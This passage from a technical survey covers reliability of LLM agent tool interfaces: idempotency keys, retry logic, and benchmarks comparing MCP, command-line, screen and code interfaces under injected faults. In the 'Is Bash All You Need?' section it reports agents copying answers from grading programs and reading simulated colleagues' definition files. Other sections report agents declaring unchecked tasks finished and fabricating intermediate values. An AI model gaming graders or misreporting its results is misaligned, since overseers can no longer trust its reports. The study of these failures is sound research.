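Li proves in general that if a service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats, an agent that keeps resending with the same key until it gets an answer will cause the effect exactly once. This also holds for a batch that stopped halfway, provided the service resumes it where it left off. It also covers duplicates created by the network, which sometimes delivers one request twice. Without a key, the shop then pays €48, while the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check. A key prevents this only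 if it was on the original request.

Idempotency keys are harder to use with agents than with ordinary programs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a program resends a stored request, whereas a model writes the request again and may word it differently. Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time window. This works while the same wrapper code handles the retries. But if the model itself reissues the request with "arrived broken" in place of "damaged", or after the time window has passed, the key changes and the shop treats the request as a new refund.

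A guarded write, such as one with the version check, also makes repetition safe. The agent repeats its request, still expecting version 7. If the original request went through, the order is at version 8 and the shop refuses the repeat. If the original is still in the queue, whichever request takes effect first moves the order to version 8, and the shop refuses the other. Only one request succeeds in either case, so the customer never gets €48.

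However, a refusal may only mean that a colleague moved the order to version 8 by correcting the address, so the agent has to read the order again to see whether the customer has been paid. If it finds no refund, it can safely send a new request for version 8, because the old one still expects version 7 and can no longer succeed. Li's impossibility proof does not apply here because it concerns writes without this kind of protection.

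In unattended work, a key or a guard limits the damage even when the agent misjudges the situation, but it may leave the outcome unknown. If a payment request times out five times in a row with the same key, the customer has not been paid twice, but the agent cannot tell whether the customer has been paid at all. Only a status query or a postcondition check can put that fact in the log.

### The same problem before agents

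Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described this problem in 1975 with a puzzle about two groups of gangsters, which Jim Gray renamed the Two Generals paradox in 1978. Two armies must attack a city at the same moment or lose, and their generals can communicate only through messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. No exchange of messages can make both generals certain that the other will attack. To see why, suppose some plan could, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The sender of the last message cannot know whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The plan must therefore work even without that message, which contradicts the assumption that no plan needs fewer.

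A refund is an easier problem because the generals have to act together, while the shop only has to pay once, sooner or later, and doesn't need to know what the agent knows. An idempotency key can therefore work for refunds, although the generals' problem has no solution. In both problems, the sender can't tell from silence whether the message got through.

A sender that repeats a message until the receiver acknowledges it provides at-least-once delivery, which means the message will arrive, possibly several times. A sender that never repeats a message provides at-most-once delivery. To cause an effect exactly once, engineers usually combine at-least-once delivery with a receiver that recognises repeats.

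*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why the network can't recognise a request that an application repeats. The network can discard copies it made itself, but if an application resends a request after a timeout, the network treats the two as different messages. In the paper's example, a remote user gets no response and starts a second login. Similarly, an agent may write a new refund request after a timeout, and only software that can link both requests to the same refund can identify the second as a repeat. The key therefore has to identify the refund, not the message.

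This is one case of their end-to-end argument, that some functions can be fully implemented only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, told the sender whenever a message reached the target computer. Applications found little use for this, because they wanted to know whether the program at the other end had acted on the message. Only that program can confirm this, with an acknowledgement that Saltzer and colleagues phrase as "I did it". MCP's `"resultType": "complete"` has the same weakness as the ARPANET's acknowledgement, since it confirms only that the server has finished answering.

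They also describe what can happen without a check at the ends. A network at MIT verified data on each hop between its gateways, and programmers assumed that this made it reliable. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data internally, where nothing checked them. The fault corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printouts. Saltzer and colleagues recommend reading the finished copy back from the disk, comparing its checksum with the original's, and starting again if they differ. This is enough for files because copying a file twice does no harm. Repeating a refund could pay the customer twice, so an agent that retries one after a failed check also needs the key.

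### Many steps in a row

Small risks add up over a long task. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that agents' success may decline roughly this way as tasks get longer, so that each agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. On such a curve, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds, which severely limits the work it can reliably do unattended.

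But an error need not ruin the task if the agent catches it. If the agent detects and repairs a share *d* of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success over 100 steps becomes (1 − 0.01(1 − *d*))<sup>100</sup>, which is 61% if it catches half of them and 90% if it catches nine in ten. Catching nine errors in ten therefore raises the success rate as much as making a tenth as many. This assumes that the repairs always work, and catching an error doesn't help if nobody can undo it, as with an irreversible payment.

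Wang and colleagues give a fuller model, in which an error can persist for some time before it makes the run fail. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never corrects errors, the run has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If an error has a 25% chance of being corrected at each step, the chance of survival rises to about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative. The interface affects the correction rate because an agent can correct an error only if some sign of it appears in what the agent observes.

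Because real steps are not independent, agents can do better or worse over a chain of tasks than the baseline predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) joined tasks into chains of 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks on their own, which predicts that it would complete about 35% of the chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result, and the rest seems to be competence. By contrast, *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a comparison by Jin and colleagues on 304 software issues. Agents fixed 58.9% of the issues when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

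*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that the assumption that errors are independent is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. The 37% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent. The case for detection and recovery doesn't depend on that figure. If anything, it is stronger when an early error spoils the steps that follow.

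### Where the argument stops

Operational ambiguity is a worst-case result. It shows that a lost reply can make any agent fail, but not how often replies get lost. Wang's experiments can't supply that rate either, because they cause the failures on purpose. If a shop loses one reply in 100,000, occasionally paying a customer twice may well cost less than rebuilding the tool.

A model may also guess well. Suppose 95% of the shop's timed-out refunds went through. An agent that always stops after a timeout is then right 95% of the time. This doesn't contradict the proof, which only rules out being right after both histories. But the rate may change when the shop moves to new servers, and the timeouts wouldn't reveal the change because they would look the same to the agent. A customer who never got the money will probably write again, while one who got it twice may not, so an agent that can't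 find out what happened should lean towards the mistake that is more likely to be reported.

A model's caution can also make some interface checks unnecessary. In Wang's own benchmark, AFT-Bench, one of three models gained nothing from a postcondition check because it already avoided the false claims the check would have caught.

The agent may be able to find the missing fact elsewhere. The refund tool emails the customer, so an agent that can search the shop's sent mail may learn that the refund went through. Ambiguity therefore depends on everything the agent can access, and a reviewer who reads only one tool's definition can find a problem that the agent would solve with a single search.

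Some facts, though, are not available anywhere when the agent needs them. A bank may refuse a pending refund two days from now, and no status query can reveal that today. The best the interface can do is report "pending", so that the agent can tell the customer the truth and a person or program can check again later.

An agent cannot distinguish two histories that produce the same observations, but it may also fail to distinguish histories whose observations differ. For example, if the only sign of a failed refund is on line 400 of a long result, the agent may miss it, even though the result differs from that of a successful refund. Experiments are therefore needed to show how an interface should present the information that logic says it must make available.

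## Experiments that change only the form of the interface

The effect of form alone is hard to measure because most changes to an interface also change what the agent can do. For example, SWE-agent's editor rejected broken edits, while the plain command line accepted them. To isolate the effect of form, an experimenter has to offer the same operations in two forms and keep the model, the tasks and the software behind the interface the same.

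### The same actions as tools and as commands

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) comes closest to this ideal. Its method, MICA, starts from one list of permitted actions and presents it either as MCP tools or as typed commands. To search a simulated shop, the agent either calls `webshop__search` with a JSON field for the query or types `bench webshop search --query 'cotton shirt'`. MICA translates both into the same internal request, which goes through the same checks and runs in the same environment. The two versions differ only in how the prompt describes the actions, how the model has to write its choice, and how results and errors are returned.

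Six models attempted 334 tasks in each form. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in ScienceWorld it does school science tasks, such as growing an orange plant from seed. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | ALFWorld, CLI | ALFWorld, MCP | WebShop, CLI | WebShop, MCP | ScienceWorld, CLI | ScienceWorld, MCP |
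|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

On ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands, but on WebShop it did better with MCP, at 64.4 against 59.5. Across all 18 comparisons, commands scored higher in ten and MCP in eight. Half of the gaps are smaller than four points and could easily be due to chance, since each environment has only 100 to 134 tasks. The 36.6-point gap is more than three times the next largest, so it is an atypical example of how badly an interface's form can suit a particular model and task. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest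 of the six models overall, always scored within four points of its MCP result when using commands.

On ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B finished a fifth of its tasks with MCP and more than half with the other interface, although 22.6% of its attempted calls failed with both. It also made more calls per task with MCP, 57 against 47. The drop therefore did not come from a higher rate of invalid calls, and a monitor that tracked only that rate would not have detected it.

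Shi and colleagues also compared the paired runs step by step. In 1,889 of the 2,004 pairs (94.3%), the runs diverged, usually near the start. Differences in wording alone did not count as divergence, and most of the divergent pairs split because the model chose a different action. Divergence need not affect the outcome, because many tasks have several good routes. In one ScienceWorld pair, the runs picked out the seed in different ways, later took the same action, and both succeeded. It would help to know, for comparison, how often two runs in the same form diverge after a trivial change to the prompt.

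To find out which part of the interface matters, the experimenters froze 338 moments from the runs and mixed the two forms, such as MCP-style descriptions with command-style answers. They sampled each of the eight combinations eight times. The required answer format had some of the largest effects. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, changing only that format from MCP to commands raised the share of unusable answers from 1% to 87%, but in complete runs with commands, the same model failed on only 5.7% of its attempts. The frozen moments were a selected set, and the sampling was more random than in the complete runs, so these tests are better evidence of which part of the interface causes failures than of how often they occur.

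### Repairing a call without changing the decision

In one WebShop run, the agent searched for "men's dress shirts" by typing a command with the query in single quotes. The apostrophe in "men's" closed the quotation early, and the command failed. The agent tried again with "mens" and got results, but it later ran out of steps. In the paired MCP run, the agent sent the same apostrophe inside JSON, where it doesn't end the string, and bought the right shirt.

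In this case the agent made a good decision but expressed it incorrectly. Shi and colleagues built DART to repair such failures. After an error, DART prompts the model to write its intended action in a neutral format and checks it against the list of permitted actions. DART then locks the decision, and the model writes the action again as an MCP call or a command. Software checks that the new text means exactly the same thing. If it doesn't, the model can try the wording once more. If that also fails, DART uses the ordinary retry procedure.

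A pillow order shows why fixing the decision is useful. The shop listed the size as 18''x18'', with pairs of apostrophes for inches. The agent's command failed because it left out the apostrophes, and the shop had no option called 18x18. DART kept the size fixed, rejected a rewrite that left them out again, and accepted the next one. Without DART, an agent might have responded to the error by choosing the 20-inch pillow, and it would have received a success message for the wrong purchase.

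The experimenters tested DART with Gemini-2.5-Flash only. With MCP, DART raised the score by 9.0 points on ALFWorld, 4.4 on WebShop and 5.3 on ScienceWorld. With commands, it raised the scores by 1.5, 0.8 and 6.7 points. It used between 4,300 and 27,100 fewer tokens per task with MCP, but more tokens with commands in two of the three environments.

These gains are encouraging, but repaired calls probably explain only part of Gemini's 4.4-point gain on WebShop, and the rest may be due to chance. In the main runs with MCP, Gemini made 8.4 calls per WebShop task and about 0.4% of its attempts failed, or three to four failures in 100 tasks. Even if every repair had raised a run's score from zero to perfect, the overall score would have risen by less than four points.

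### Well-formed calls and well-chosen calls

A schema should at least reduce badly written calls. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested this on eight software troubleshooting tasks, with limits of three to twelve steps. One group of runs had tool descriptions in prose, another had JSON schemas, and a third had the same schemas plus detailed error messages naming the faulty field. Software generated the prose and the schemas from the same source, so both contained the same rules.

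| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that could not run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-formed but ill-chosen calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by about a third, but ill-chosen calls tripled. Malformed and ill-chosen calls together came to 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with schemas, out of an average limit of seven steps. Nearly every step was wrong in both cases, and schemas mostly changed the type of error. The rise in ill-chosen calls doesn't mean that schemas make models choose worse, because the experimenters counted a call as ill-chosen only if it was well formed. Many of the malformed calls may have been poor choices too.

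The model was a version of Qwen2.5 with only half a billion parameters. A test on such a small model can show that a schema makes calls better formed even when the model understands very little of the task. It can't show whether schemas help agents finish their work, because a model that always fails will fail with or without one. The identical results in the last two columns also don't show that detailed error messages are useless, since a model that can't solve the task gains little from a better explanation of one mistake.

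A schema can make errors harder to detect when the model using it is weak. The server rejects a malformed call, and the rejection appears in the record, but it runs a well-formed but pointless call and reports success. Fewer rejected calls are therefore not by themselves evidence of a better agent.

Schemas are usually verbose, so a shorter notation might work better. Deja (2026) designed one for business workflows, called *tok*, and tested it on four models. The usual standard, BPMN, describes a process such as an interlibrary loan as a diagram, which programs store in XML, a text format that surrounds each item with labels. Tok puts one statement on each line. The loan process takes 134 tokens in tok and 699 in XML, excluding the drawing. The models read 87 prose descriptions of processes and wrote each process in both notations. They had a one-page guide and up to four attempts, and saw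 a checking program's messages between attempts.

Every model produced valid XML for every description. With tok, a compact notation none of them had seen before, validity ranged from 85.7% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 25% fewer tokens with tok than with XML on one set of descriptions and 19% fewer on the other. But gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model, used nearly twice as many tokens with tok because it needed more attempts. A compact notation saves money only if the model learns it quickly. For a weaker model, a familiar format can be cheaper even when it is five times as long.

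Valid output often did not match the description. Deja measured how well the order of activities matched a reference answer, where 1 is a perfect score. The average scores for the runs above were between 0.35 and 0.54, with little difference between the notations. The tok checker flags 98.2% of 1,411 deliberately inserted faults, while the standard XML checkers flag 85.8%, but it can only find faults in how a diagram is constructed, so it passes a well-formed diagram of the wrong process.

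The instructions for handling a checker's warnings also affected the results. Deja told some agents that wrote XML to fix every warning, and let others justify a warning instead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced valid files for every description under the strict instructions, but for only 83.3% of one set of descriptions under the lenient ones. The instructions also differed in length and other details, but it is plausible that an agent allowed to justify a warning will sometimes leave it unfixed in the finished work.

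The oddest effect came from a parameter's name. Another open-weight model, Beam, wrote valid XML for every description when the experimenters' software passed its answer to the checker. When Beam had to call the checker itself, over 90% of its calls contained no document, and under the strict instructions only about 24% of its final files were valid. Deja traced this to the parameter's name, `xml`. After Deja renamed it `text`, the same document arrived in all three calls. The tool's definition was correct, so the fault could be found only by testing the tool with the model that would use it.

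### Screens against commands

Comparisons between screen and command-line interfaces are less tightly controlled, because the two seldom offer exactly the same operations. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave screen agents and command-line agents the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting files and the same checks of the final state. The screen agents could only look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents had to use commands from CLI-Anything, a project that gives ordinary applications a command-line interface. They could not work around missing commands by writing their own programs or editing files directly.

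The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, using the stronger GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The gap was larger when the same model used both interfaces. GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% of the tasks with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% with the screen and 24.3% with commands. The best command-line agent took 188 seconds per task, and the best screen agent took 456.

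However, much of this gap reflects missing commands. The CLI-Anything commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual conditions that the final checks tested. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the commands to cover those conditions, success rose to 69.3%. This is an upper bound, because people building tools for real work don't know in advance what will be checked. Still, it suggests that commands usually fall short because somebody has to write one for everything the application can do, while the screen already shows these functions. *CLI-Anything* (2026) addresses this by generating command-line wrappers that operate the real software, but these can have gaps too.

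The command-line and screen agents also failed for different reasons. In a sample of 80 failed command-line runs, 93.8% failed because a command was missing or did not behave as described. Some of those agents followed the instructions correctly and still produced a wrong file. In 61.3% of 80 failed screen runs, the agent made a mistake in the sequence of operations, such as skipping a confirmation. In the rest, it could not find the right menu or control. A screen also supplies defaults, such as the name of a new object, which a command-line agent has to guess. These guesses produced files that looked right but failed the checks.

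Other studies show how much the choice of tasks can affect the result. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed fewer tasks through the command line than the same model did through the screen, even though it could write its own programs. It took 141 seconds per task, compared with 622 through the screen. But Zhou and colleagues drew their tasks from the OpenComputer collection, so the two results are not independent. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found the opposite on phones, where every command-line agent outperformed every screen agent on 45 tasks. The experimenters had chosen tasks that suited the command line, such as filtering many records or adding up figures. The command-line agents also included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex, whereas the screen agents used models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

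The phone study did find one weakness of screens. No screen agent passed more than 11% of the tasks that spanned several apps. An agent that sees one screenshot at a time has to remember what the previous app showed, while an agent that uses commands can save the result to a file or pass it to the next program.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared four ways for agents to shop online: browsing pages, calling MCP tools, searching an index built from the sites' pages, and using NLWeb, which lets a site answer questions in ordinary language. The last three beat browsing by an average of nine points on F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrongly included products. The gap was largest for precise requests. Every agent did poorly on vague requests and on finding the cheapest product.

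### Separate calls against written code

An agent can call tools one at a time, or it can write a short program that makes the calls, as in the earlier example of the travel expenses. *ProgAgent* (2026) calls the first form direct tool calling and the second programmatic tool calling.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared code with separate tool calls on 309 standard exercises, using 14 models. Code did at least as well as separate calls for 11 of them. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained the most, 10.6 points each, but most of the other gains were small enough to be chance. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points, largely because they wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed an actual line break, which made it crash. GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5, which handled code well, so the results don't fit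 neatly with the divide Patel and colleagues see between older and newer models.

Code worked better for large numbers of calls. When a task needed more than about 70 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped issuing separate calls altogether, while the programs it wrote handled 100. But on exercises with only a few independent calls, code scored 14 points lower on average across the 14 models, partly because of the same line-break problem.

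The exercises never contacted a real service. Each function returned the inputs it had received, and the scoring program compared them with the right answer. This is a serious limitation for tasks in which one call depends on the result of another. The model wrote both calls in a single program, worked out the intermediate value from its own knowledge, and received full credit. This is harmless when the value is the area of a square, but if it is a customer's balance, the agent has fabricated it by treating as fact a value that no tool supplied. Code's measured advantage on such chains was 15 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and some of that may be credit for skipping a step that real work requires.

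*Is Bash All You Need?* tested agents on more realistic office work. One set of tasks took place in a simulated software company with chat, file storage and artificial colleagues, and the other used documents and spreadsheets from banking, consulting and law. The experiment also included a third interface, bash, the unrestricted Linux command line. Average scores were as follows.

| Tasks and model | Separate tool calls | Code restricted to the same tools | Command line |
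|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| Professional documents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| Professional documents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

Code restricted to the same tools used fewer tokens than separate calls but was rarely more accurate. The command line was better throughout, and adding the tools alongside it made no detectable difference. So at least part of the benefit came from the agent being able to do more, not simply from writing code. The experimenters wrote the 60 tools for the software company themselves, and the command line could reach functions of the company's services that those tools did not cover.

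During development, some command-line agents used their wider access to find the grading programs in a public repository and copy the answers, and others read the files that defined their artificial colleagues instead of asking them. The experimenters blocked both shortcuts before the final runs. A model judge, a language model that assesses the record of a run, sorted the remaining failures in the software company. Agents with separate tools mostly left work incomplete or ran into access errors, while agents with the command line most often declared the task finished without checking. The command line produced fewer failures, but a larger share of them probably looked like successes.

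### Moving the whole procedure into the tool

Designers can also build most of the model's decisions into the tool. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, did this for a physicist who studies the light that thin films give off when illuminated. The physicist's analysis fits a curve to the light at each of 21 power levels and calculates an exponent for how brightness grows with power. The researchers interviewed the physicist about every step and wrote the answers into 22 typed functions, so that the model only had to choose a function and its inputs.

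They then ran the same request four times each on their own system and on three commercial models, which wrote their own analysis code. The fixed tool returned an exponent of 1.025 every time. GPT-5.5 gave values from 0.899 to 1.000, finding one peak in the light in its first run and two in the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a unit conversion in all four runs and produced no valid results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excellent-looking values, from 1.001 to 1.025, but in most runs it had analysed the wrong peak, an error that a reader who checked only the exponent would have missed.

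This experiment tested more than form, since the tool contained the physicist's method and the commercial models received only a general request. A fairer comparison would have given those models the interview answers as well. The experiment also used a single dataset, with four runs per system. Adamidis and colleagues claim only that the code-writing models failed to reproduce their results on this task, under normal use.

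Consistency helps someone who checks an agent's work, because any change in the result must come from new data, new inputs or a new version of the tool. But a consistent tool can still be wrong. The first version used the wrong type of curve, among other mistakes, and seven of the physicist's 30 interview answers contradicted it, yet it would have returned the same number every time. When a model writes new code for each run, the user can at least see from disagreement between runs that something is unsettled. A fixed tool removes that sign, so its author has to check it against known results before anyone relies on it.

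### Why no form wins everywhere

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, built one harness for seven families of models and found that the families worked best with different forms of the same tool. GPT models work best when they edit files through a particular patch format. Grok-4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files but better with separate tools that did the same things, and line numbers hindered it although they helped most other models. Gupta and colleagues regard these differences as by-products of training. If that is right, a new version of a model may reverse them, and a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

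The harness can matter more than the choice between MCP and commands. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* compares 13 cases in which the same harness and model completed a GitHub task with both interfaces. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as commands, but the median was 0.93, so the typical difference was small. Among runs that used only commands, the harness that used the most tokens used 28 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Three of 19 runs failed with each interface.

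A mistake in that experiment shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. One configuration file contained the name of a password variable instead of the password, so GitHub rejected every MCP call. The run still ended normally, with part of the task done, an ordinary-looking cost and no error in the experimenters' records. Only the agent's closing message mentioned the variable. Failed runs seemed to account for over 40% of the money spent on MCP before the experimenters corrected the mistake, compared with 12.9% afterwards.

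The evidence favors commands for jobs that combine many records or pass data between programs, provided that the commands exist and a sandbox can contain any damage. It favors screens for applications whose functions are not available as commands, and fixed tools for procedures that must not vary. When MCP tools and commands offer exactly the same operations, neither is consistently better, and for a capable model the difference is often small.

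Even that last conclusion rests on narrow evidence. MICA tested only small or inexpensive models, in text games and a simulated shop. The agent could type only one command at a time and could not join commands together or write a script, so it lacked the features that make a real command line powerful. Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes with quotation marks and line breaks, but the experiments provide less evidence about whether they will choose the right action or check it afterwards. Simulated environments also tend to report the result of each call faithfully, whereas a real service may lose the reply.

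## Experiments in which the outcome of an action is uncertain

Fault injection means making a tool fail on purpose, in a known way, to see what the agent does. An experimenter might let a payment go through and then drop the reply, or change a record just before the agent writes to it. Because the experimenter knows what happened, they can count double payments, which a benchmark misses if it checks only that the customer got the money.

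### The same fault with two interfaces

Wang built AFT-Bench to test the argument about operational ambiguity. The benchmark pairs runs that have the same task, starting data, fault, model and control program but differ in one feature of the interface. For example, after a lost reply, one agent can safely repeat its request because the service recognises the repeat, while the other gets only a timeout.

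Wang first ran the tests with a scripted agent, then froze the tasks and the scoring. Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol then worked through six workloads, producing 2,385 rows of results. The scoring program read the outcome from the stored data, not from the agent's final message, and counted a refusal as correct when the task's rules required it.

| Feature added to the interface | Problem the agent faced | Pairs | Effect (95% interval) |
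|---|---|---|---|
| Tools loaded on demand | A long list of tools | 72 | 4,013 fewer tokens (1,976 to 6,231) |
| A way to resume a call | A brief interruption | 72 | 100 points more recoveries |
| Progress stored outside the running process | The process loses its memory | 72 | 100 points more recoveries |
| Recognition of repeated requests | A reply lost after the action went through | 72 | 56.9 points fewer duplicate effects (37.5 to 76.4) |
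| Guards on writes | A stale record or withdrawn permission | 72 | 50.0 points fewer unsafe commits (30.6 to 68.1) |
| A postcondition check | A false report of the outcome | 144 | 27.8 points fewer wrong final claims (18.1 to 37.5) |

An unsafe commit is a change that goes through when it no longer should, for instance because a colleague has edited the record or a manager has withdrawn the agent's permission. Guards are especially useful in unattended work because the service stops the mistake even if the model does not detect that anything has changed. When Wang repeated the safety tests with SQLite, a database that keeps its records on disk, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe commits, and the stronger ones produced none.

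The two 100-point effects follow almost entirely from the design of the tests. In one test, Wang interrupted a call and compared an interface that could resume it with one that could not. In the other, Wang wiped the process's memory and compared an interface that had stored the progress elsewhere with one that had not. A model can't use a missing operation or read unsaved progress. Every pair came out the same way for all three models, so the tests confirm that the features work and that no model found a way around their absence. They don't show how much resuming would help in a workload where only some interruptions matter.

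The postcondition check reduced wrong final claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but did not reduce them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled reduction of 27.8 points is the average of these three results and does not represent any one model. GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence from the check and could use it, but it already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid the false claims without it. If that caution meant leaving outcomes open, the check might still have helped by turning uncertain reports into definite ones, which a count of wrong claims would not show.

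In a smaller test with 27 pairs, an action only partly succeeded but the reply overstated the result. Here the check raised the share of pairs with correct final claims by 51.9 percentage points.

The search found 1.4 percentage points more of the needed tools with on-demand loading than with the full list, and the interval ruled out any meaningful loss. On-demand loading saved an average of about 4,013 tokens across lists of 10 to 1,000 tools, so a system with 15 tools should save much less.

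### Checking before trying again

A postcondition check can also decide whether to repeat an action. Mansoor and colleagues put such a check in a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code between the agent and the tool. It works as follows:

1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes that on and stops.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, as with a timeout, the wrapper waits and then reads the records to see whether the postcondition holds.
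4. If the check returns "true", the wrapper reports success. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If it returns "unknown", the wrapper waits longer and looks again.
5. When the wrapper runs out of attempts, it reports failure.

The value "unknown" allows for records that are slow to update, but if the final check still returns "unknown", the last step reports "failure" to the agent. The action may have gone through, and the agent may then start again under a new key. It would be safer to return "unknown" to the agent and write it in the log.

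In the main experiment, Gemini Flash-Lite did two simulated office tasks: recording an invoice and activating a customer, which meant creating a record, setting its status and sending exactly one welcome message. At the high fault level, 35% of calls timed out after dispatch, and other faults delayed updates, left changes half finished or caused conflicts. On the customer task, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% and raised success from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, duplicates fell from 76% to 20%, but success hardly changed because it was already 96%. Measuring only success would have missed nearly all of the wrapper's benefit on the invoice task.

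Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The improvements at the high fault level are too large to be chance, apart from the small change in success on the invoice task. However, two of the six reductions in duplicates are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The baseline was also weak because its prompt told the agent to retry failed calls directly, without checking the records or using keys. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of the wrapper over an agent that follows bad instructions.

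In a separate comparison at the medium fault level, Mansoor and colleagues tested a version that checks but never retries. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full procedure and 58% and 42% for blind retrying. Checking without retrying thus did at least as well as the full procedure. Retrying can repair a real failure, but each retry is also another chance for a fault. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the same procedure had succeeded in 100% of runs on the same task and at the same fault level in the main experiment, which used a different configuration.

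Li tried the same idea on newer models that were not instructed to retry blindly, and the wrapper made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 77% of its tasks without a duplicate, both with and without the wrapper. Adding the wrapper took GPT-6 Sol from 79% to 78% and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models, from 59% to 62%. Strong models already check before they retry, so the wrapper mainly repeats what they do.

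### Duplicates that checking does not prevent

The retest was part of LIMBO, the largest of these experiments. In 25,930 runs, Li gave nine models access to six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injected twelve kinds of fault. A ledger recorded every action that took effect. The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate under four of the faults. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which did not complete the full set.

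| What happened to the request | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It went through, but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| It timed out and went through 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

When an action finishes but the reply is lost, better models nearly solve the problem, because they read the records and find the finished action. They do much worse when the request is still in progress, as expected from the formal argument. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and posted it again. The original post then appeared as well, and the agent reported the task as completed. Stronger models have almost no advantage when the network delivers a request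 twice, because no error prompts them to check.

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for delayed requests, at 25%. In a run with the same announcement and the same fault, it asked a human operator instead of posting again. Unexpectedly, agents caused fewer duplicates when a service had no way to read an action back. They then usually asked the operator, and only 13% of runs with a fault produced duplicates. When a lookup existed, they relied on it, and the rate was 28% to 31%. A lookup that omits pending requests can therefore do more harm than having none. Designers can reduce this risk by including pending requests in the lookup, or at least by stating how long a request may stay pending.

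Additional safety software caused a similar problem. Li tested a guard that sent the model a notice that the guard would check the records before any identical retry. With this notice, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its rate of duplicates after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%. The guard couldn't detect pending requests either. Automatic retries inside the harness were worse. They lowered the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated the action before the model received any sign of a problem.

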